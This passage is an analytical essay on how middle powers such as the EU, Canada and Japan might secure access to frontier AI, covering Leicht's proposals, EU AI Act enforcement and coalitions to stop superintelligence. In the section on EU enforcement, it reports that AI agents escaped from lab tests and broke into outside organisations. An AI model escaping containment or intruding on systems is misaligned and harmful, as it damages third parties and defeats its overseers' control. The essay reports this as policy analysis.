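Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is trying a cheaper route. Its *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) announced a €125 million competition to find new kinds of models instead of joining the race to build large language models. The plan was to fund ten teams for 24 months from July 2026, then advance up to three winners in autumn 2028, each in a position to raise €1 billion. Leicht doubts that a new approach would let Europe avoid the cost of computing. Searching for one also takes compute, and the big labs have repeatedly found new methods themselves. Still, €125 million is little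 to spend on a long shot, as long as ministers don't mistake the competition for a plan to secure access to frontier AI.

Brookings proposes a middle course between importing frontier AI and racing to build it. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, computing and testing, while companies and governments would build their own applications on top. The partners would keep using American and Chinese models where these are cheap and safe, but have enough of their own to avoid subordination.

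This is a sensible but expensive aim. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, including energy, chips and industrial adaptation, and concedes that existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions. A shared effort would still depend on American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Washington may also object. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling countries that they cannot combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's, but could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

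### Leicht's $500 billion project

During the Fable shutdown, Leicht worked out what a serious attempt to reach the frontier would take. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) had already cited CERN and Airbus as precedents for a joint lab. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) added a budget of roughly $500 billion over four years, which he offers as a guess at the order of magnitude.

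| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to soften domestic opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing for the first months, mostly rented | 25 |
| Power supply and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The largest item would buy about 3 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which together would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. The electricity estimate looks low because the $3 billion it includes for running costs would pay for only about one year at full load, at $60 per megawatt-hour. Correcting this would barely change the total.

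The project would operate like a private lab, with highly paid researchers hired from American competitors. A senior official from each country would handle relations with its government. Leicht expects the project to release its first model soon after the data centres open, a few months behind the frontier, and possibly a frontier model within two years.

His likely founding members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Their combined GDP was about $25 trillion in 2025, so $125 billion a year would cost them 0.5% of GDP. If the UK, Japan and South Korea joined, combined GDP would rise to about $35 trillion and the yearly cost would fall to just under 0.4%. For a country that spends 2% of GDP on defence, the cost would equal about a quarter of its defence budget, or less in the larger coalition. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay could add $100 billion, and that by the time governments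 had agreed to the higher price, it might have risen to $1 trillion. For the smaller coalition, that would be 1% of GDP a year.

The sums are affordable for the group, but each member has reasons to leave. The US could, for example, offer Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for staying out. Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably decline to join for now, since they still hope to do better by dealing with Washington directly. He would make members pay most of their share in advance, with no refund if they quit. That would discourage members from leaving later but make governments more reluctant to sign.

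The US would have other ways to retaliate. It could refuse to export the chips or stop American labs from selling the coding agents that the project would need until it had its own. It could also impose tariffs on unrelated goods or withhold intelligence, a serious threat to Europe because of the war in Ukraine. Leicht suggests that the coalition defend itself by threatening to cut off the supply of ASML's machines and other inputs to chipmaking. He hopes that Nvidia, which depends on these, would then argue the project's case in Washington. But if the coalition used its best bargaining assets this way, it could not also trade them for access.

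The summary of the interview by Reed says that Leicht "thinks middle powers should band together and build their own frontier models." It adds that he doesn't expect this to happen and prefers integration with the US. In the interview itself, Leicht says he is "not sold" on the project. He would change his mind if governments really wanted it and the US blocked the alternative, for instance by restricting chip exports to allied data centres. But the project needs 3 million of the same chips, so if Washington had already stopped exporting them, the coalition would have a reason to build but no way to do it.

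guywj worries that such a daunting price could become an argument for doing nothing. Leicht's dismissal of smaller efforts makes that more likely. He argues that if access stays open, a country is better off importing, and if it closes, a fast follower won't be good enough. In February, however, he had recommended keeping one as a fallback. The two positions fit together if the fallback's job is only to keep hospitals and ministries running during a cut-off, without matching foreign competitors. That seems worth paying for, since the restrictions so far have been partial or temporary.

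### Whether fast followers are falling behind

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that middle powers pool money and talent to build a fast follower, an open model one or two steps behind the frontier. It would be meant to keep the market competitive, so it would protect them from price gouging more than from being cut off. Leicht doubts that the US would welcome it. If the model stayed four months behind, everyone would have access to every dangerous capability within four months, and American labs would have only that long to profit from each new model.

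He also expects followers to fall further behind. Until now they could see the models they were trying to match and often learn from their outputs, but this will be harder once labs restrict access to their best models.

Leicht's estimates of the lag are too rough to show whether it is growing. In *Cut Off* he put fast followers six to nine months behind the frontier, but in June he told 80,000 Hours that open models were about four months behind.

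A fair test would need to repeat one measure over several years and include the models that labs keep for themselves or for selected customers, because Leicht expects those models to pull further ahead. Brookings notes that, for now, countries can get Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier at very low cost. A country that chose one as its fallback would depend on a Chinese developer for newer versions.

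### Hedging before the answer is known

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Leicht's Carnegie colleagues Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) plan for this uncertainty with four scenarios: Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World. The scenarios differ in how fast the frontier is moving and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large, so the US has both the means and the motive to restrict its best models. The three colleagues consider supply-chain leverage useful in almost every future, and most useful in the dangerous ones.

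If the premium stays small, Caudron's advice to focus on adoption looks right, and an expensive access deal would waste money. If it grows, guaranteed access becomes more valuable, and the US government has more reason to interfere with it. A government that doesn't know which to expect should start with measures that are useful either way, such as making its software work with several models. Measuring the premium regularly would help it judge when to spend more.

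Domestic compute is the harder choice, because it takes years to build and may be impossible to get once a crisis starts. A country that hosts an American lab's data centre can switch it off, but that doesn't give the country the right or the ability to run other models there. Countries that want a fallback therefore need to own some chips, and to buy them while the US still allows the sale.

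## What AI safety policy should aim at in middle powers

Countries that import frontier AI have little control over how safely the labs build it. Many AI safety advocates, who worry about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, want to use these countries' laws and diplomacy to change what American and Chinese labs do. Leicht wants these advocates to give this up and help middle powers cope with AI built elsewhere.

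### Treaties before and after a crisis

Leicht was at first doubtful about treaties, arguing in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (March 2025) that countries were very unlikely to agree on meaningful rules before advanced AI arrived. The US builds most frontier models and could pass its own laws if it wanted to change them. Outsiders would need to see model weights or training processes to check compliance, and the US and China increasingly guard these as secrets. Middle powers had no leverage and knew less about AI than the governments they hoped to restrain. Washington might also see any proposal from them as an attempt to catch up.

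Diplomacy also moves more slowly than AI. The EU's AI Act started as technical market regulation. When AI became a mainstream topic, ministers and heads of government reopened compromises their officials had already reached, and the law almost failed. Leicht expects a broad treaty to run into the same trouble every time a government notices something new about AI.

Leicht thinks narrow agreements are more likely after something has gone wrong. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped an arms race only when Britain could no longer afford it and the US had little need for more ships. A large cyberattack or an engineered pathogen might create a similar opening for agreements on AI. Leaders would then negotiate in a hurry, so he wants experts to draft short measures in advance that a summit could adopt one at a time. He also wants them to brief likely mediators, such as Switzerland, Qatar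 and India. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only through a crisis.

This is sensible preparation for disasters that countries can survive. It offers little to someone who fears that the first disaster will be irreversible, so some safety advocates keep looking for ways to act earlier.

### Whether European law can change American models

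In January 2026 Leicht extended his argument to domestic law. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* criticizes policy in one country that is meant to change how developers build frontier AI in another, which could be called development-focused safety policy. Leicht includes in this category rules that formally cover only sales within a country, because a lab that needs that market and can't build a separate model for it has to change its model for everyone. The spread of European rules in this way is known as the Brussels effect.

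Leicht's main example is the AI Act. He concedes that the safety chapter of its Code of Practice, which labs can sign to show that they comply, is an effective tool. But he doubts that the EU could enforce it once it became a real burden, because the labs would ask the US administration for help. Europe exported its data protection law partly because mid-level officials built it up before politicians paid much attention, whereas politicians are already paying attention to AI.

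Lawyers disagree about whether the Brussels effect applies to AI, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both views. One is that a lab can sell the same model everywhere and give Europeans more paperwork. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so labs that sign will follow them worldwide rather than pay for separate versions.

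Leicht is right that the EU has delayed much of the AI Act. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the EU's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information or access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model from the market. It prefers to hold technical talks first and use these powers only if the talks fail.

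The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By mid-October the Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped from tests during the summer and broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a news report that the Office had found the labs' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, though officially it was still assessing the labs' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts question whether it covers incidents during testing.

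None of this refutes Leicht yet, since he doubted only enforcement that a lab would find burdensome. A large fine, or an order to change how a lab tests its agents, would properly test his claim, especially if Washington objected. Withdrawing a frontier model is the Commission's harshest power and also the hardest to use, because European firms would lose access, as they did under the American export controls in June.

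However, the incidents expose a gap in Leicht's approach. The agents did damage before anyone had deployed them, so rules about deployment would not have applied. Better defences at the target organisations might have helped, but so might better containment at the labs, which only development-focused policy would require.

Few other governments have tried to impose such a requirement. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier lab and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Leicht's claim that domestic law can't restrain foreign labs therefore rests largely on one case, which is still in its first months.

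Leicht is more dismissive of the campaign for the UN to adopt red lines, or internationally agreed limits on AI. He suspects that most people with real power over AI have never heard of it. Some supporters want the red lines in place for when politicians start to care. That resembles Leicht's own advice to keep proposals ready for a crisis, but he wanted modest measures for particular emergencies. Red lines would require the US to accept limits on its own developers, and he sees no way that any American government would let other countries dictate those.

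### What the effort costs safety advocates

Leicht argues that development-focused work also does harm. American safety advocates often have to deny that they want to import European regulation, and each campaign to constrain the US from abroad makes that denial less convincing. The same campaigns also use up a middle power's scarce leverage on the world's behalf. Leicht complains that safety advocates have hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race. He thinks that is a bad reason, although he accepts that such projects may be poor investments.

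A politician who thinks an organisation puts a global mission before the country's interests won't ask it for advice on other issues either, such as industrial strategy or cyber defence. Leicht says that some groups have already changed their focus but work quietly and avoid association with the rest of the movement. Safety groups also have limited money and few skilled people, so he doesn't think they can simply add national strategy to what they already do.

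Leicht's evidence for the reputational damage is mostly his own observation of policy circles. The damage was limited enough that California still passed SB 53, a frontier model safety law, in 2025. His argument about the trade-off in talent is more convincing. He describes many bright people who want to help their home countries but end up working on American policy because few institutions will hire them to do anything else.

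### Safety work at home

Leicht proposes four kinds of work and argues that each should matter to people who care mainly about catastrophic risk.

| Work | Why Leicht counts it as safety |
|---|---|
| Defences against misuse | Criminals and terrorists may target rich populations whose governments are badly prepared |
| Protection from mass impoverishment | A government that can't tax the labs may be unable to support people who lose their jobs |
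| Prevention of conflict | States may attack while AI gives them a temporary advantage, or before a rival gains one |
| Competent national strategy | Governments that understand AI are less likely to make desperate choices |

Leicht is most persuasive when he argues for defences. The United States might regulate a dangerous model, but a government that can't do so has to protect its hospitals and power grids instead. European countries are already spending more on their armed forces, and advocates could seek funding for this work from those budgets. Some of the resulting technology would protect other countries too.

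Impoverishment is terrible, but most safety advocates organise around other dangers. None of the four reduces the chance that an American lab loses control of a system it is building. Leicht answers that middle powers can't do much about that today, but might be able to if they first became strong by pursuing their own interests. They could then act as a third centre of power on AI, alongside the US and China.

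A Nigerian commenter in an online discussion of the essay objected that this advice assumes a state can already act on its national interest. Canada and the EU have functioning institutions and enough economic weight for the labs to notice them. Nigeria has a strong technology sector but almost no say in the decisions, so it first needs to gain one before others settle the rules. The commenter agreed that better-placed countries should follow Leicht's advice, but wanted them to help others take part as well.

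Leicht wrote for advanced economies, so the objection limits the scope of his argument more than it refutes it. Exclusion does occur; according to Schwab and colleagues, no African state took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty. But they also report that Nigeria and Kenya are drafting duties for AI providers that are among the most demanding in their sample. A country can evidently write ambitious rules without having much influence over the companies they cover.

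Some experts and funders have moved in Leicht's direction. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial, and focuses on access to foreign models because a successful European project would cost so much. It also covers economic strength and protection from AI-enabled shocks. This is close to Leicht's programme, but the paper leaves out how to spread AI adoption and distribute the gains. Its contributors wrote it independently of any government, so it doesn't show that Europe's leaders agree.

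Leicht had also asked funders to issue public calls for work on middle powers. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures issued one, offering about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* lists Leicht as one of six advisers. The call covers awareness and leverage, as he wanted, but it also has a heading on using leverage to make AI safer, and it credits the AI Act with already doing so. Applications closed on 23 October, with final decisions due within about eight weeks. It is not yet clear whether the money will go mainly to national strategy or to influence over the labs.

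### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Leicht wrote his January essay partly in reply to a plan from Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign against developing superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant thinking. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the two organisations expect a race to build it to end in one of three ways: one country gains decisive power over all the others, humanity loses control of the AI, or a country that is falling behind starts a major war to stop the leader.

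The strategy of siding with a superpower has been called the "Vassal's Wager". For it to succeed, the superpower has to win the AI race, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war. If a government put the chances of these at 60%, 80% and 80%, each assuming the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 38%. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower ignored its sovereignty.

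Leicht's allied integration looks a lot like this wager. He can accept it because he doubts that either superpower will win through a single decisive breakthrough. Conjecture and ControlAI think that once AI automates the main steps of AI research, the leader will improve its systems faster than anyone else, and no one will be able to catch up. If they are right, better factories and access contracts would only delay a country's loss of power.

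*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* instead proposes a binding agreement among middle powers. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would together impose sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

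The plan would supplement a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by MIRI, an American research institute. MIRI wants the US and China to lead, while Conjecture and ControlAI want to create enough pressure to make both countries join. The latter two groups think milder measures might work if countries adopt them early. A superpower that believes it is close to total victory would accept enormous economic losses, so threats would then have to go further.

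The agreement would take effect once its members together had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Rough figures for 2025 show which condition is harder to meet.

| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Canada and Australia | 21% | 6% |
| The same, with the UK, Japan and South Korea | 30% | 9% |
| The same, with India | 33% | 27% |

Rich democracies could meet the economic condition alone, but to meet the other condition they would need India or several other very populous countries. The plan therefore depends on the kind of state that the Nigerian commenter says nobody invites.

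Leicht praises the two organisations for describing honestly what it would take to stop superintelligence from outside, but treats their account as proof that this can't work. Members would have to commit everything with no way to back out, while each could gain a great deal by defecting. They also have very different politics. The US would resent foreigners trying to regulate its economy without its voters' consent, and this would hurt safety advocates everywhere.

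The record of middle-power coalitions supports Leicht. Nagy and Ping (2025), in *Why Middle Power Coalition Strategies Fail Against Great Powers*, blame economic dependence and strategic defection for the weakness of several past and proposed groupings. They cite the lack of a coordinated response to American tariff threats. A coalition could punish members that leave, but harsh penalties would make governments slower to join.

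A pause might need less coercion if the superpowers came to want one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that stopping is against a state's interests. In an invented example, a superpower values winning at 100, a mutual pause at 50 and losing control of its AI at −200. If its rival has stopped, racing on alone is worth 100 − 300*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of losing control, so stopping is better if *p* is above one in six. A government that puts the risk at 5% will keep racing, while one that puts it at 30% will stop out of self-interest, provided it can check that its rival has stopped too.

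What leaders believe about the risk therefore matters more than the design of the penalties. Leicht notes that some advocates see survival as every country's first national interest, but replies that nobody has had much success persuading governments of this. His proposal to teach governments about AI might help, since leaders who take AI's power seriously are more likely to take losing control of it seriously.

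### Binding superintelligence instead of stopping it

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a plan in May 2026 that falls between these positions. Middle powers would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances, then use that leverage to ensure that superintelligent systems refuse to help the US or China disempower them.

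Leicht would find most of the first stage familiar. Forethought cites him on the threat to access, recommends compute-for-access deals, and advises countries to build factories and robots instead of their own frontier AI. It is more optimistic than he is about how much of the profit will go to countries outside the US, because they have most of the factories, skilled workers and business relationships that AI needs. If AI companies kept 30% of the gains and owners outside the US received 60% of the rest, those owners would get 42% of the total.

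Leicht and Forethought differ sharply over China. Forethought thinks the US will take middle powers' requests for access seriously only if they have an alternative, and that the only serious one is to offer China their chips and chipmaking equipment. It admits that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider. Leicht fears dependence on China, and a government that prepared to switch sides could lose the American access it was trying to protect. Forethought also suggests that allies might eventually demand the means to destroy American data centres if the US cut them off. This goes well beyond Leicht's idea that host countries could threaten to turn off the power to data centres in their own territory.

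The second stage is development-focused policy by Leicht's definition, since it would change how American developers design their most powerful systems. Forethought argues that the US could still grow as rich as it liked and would lose only the ability to conquer or coerce its allies. But the promise would hold only if the US couldn't retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. That means permanently handing military and political power to a machine, which Forethought concedes might seem insane to Americans. Other countries would also struggle to verify the promise, because they would need to know whether the AI could defeat everyone trying to override it, and they couldn't learn that by inspecting the training process.

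Leicht and Forethought also disagree about when middle powers should make safety demands. Leicht wants countries to become strong first and hopes that influence over AI development will follow. Forethought expects their leverage to shrink as the US pulls ahead, so it wants them to press for limits throughout, starting with openness about the rules that govern AI in the US government and a requirement that military AI obey international law. Leicht's own diagnosis supports Forethought's approach, because if the terms available to middle powers get worse every year, a country that puts off its safety demands until it is strong may never make them.

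A country can ask for safety measures early without threatening anyone. If it hosts a lab's data centre, it could put a few safety terms in the same contract that guarantees access, such as prompt notice whenever the lab's agents escape from a test. These terms would be a small burden on the lab and would give the host a direct reason to care how the lab builds its models.
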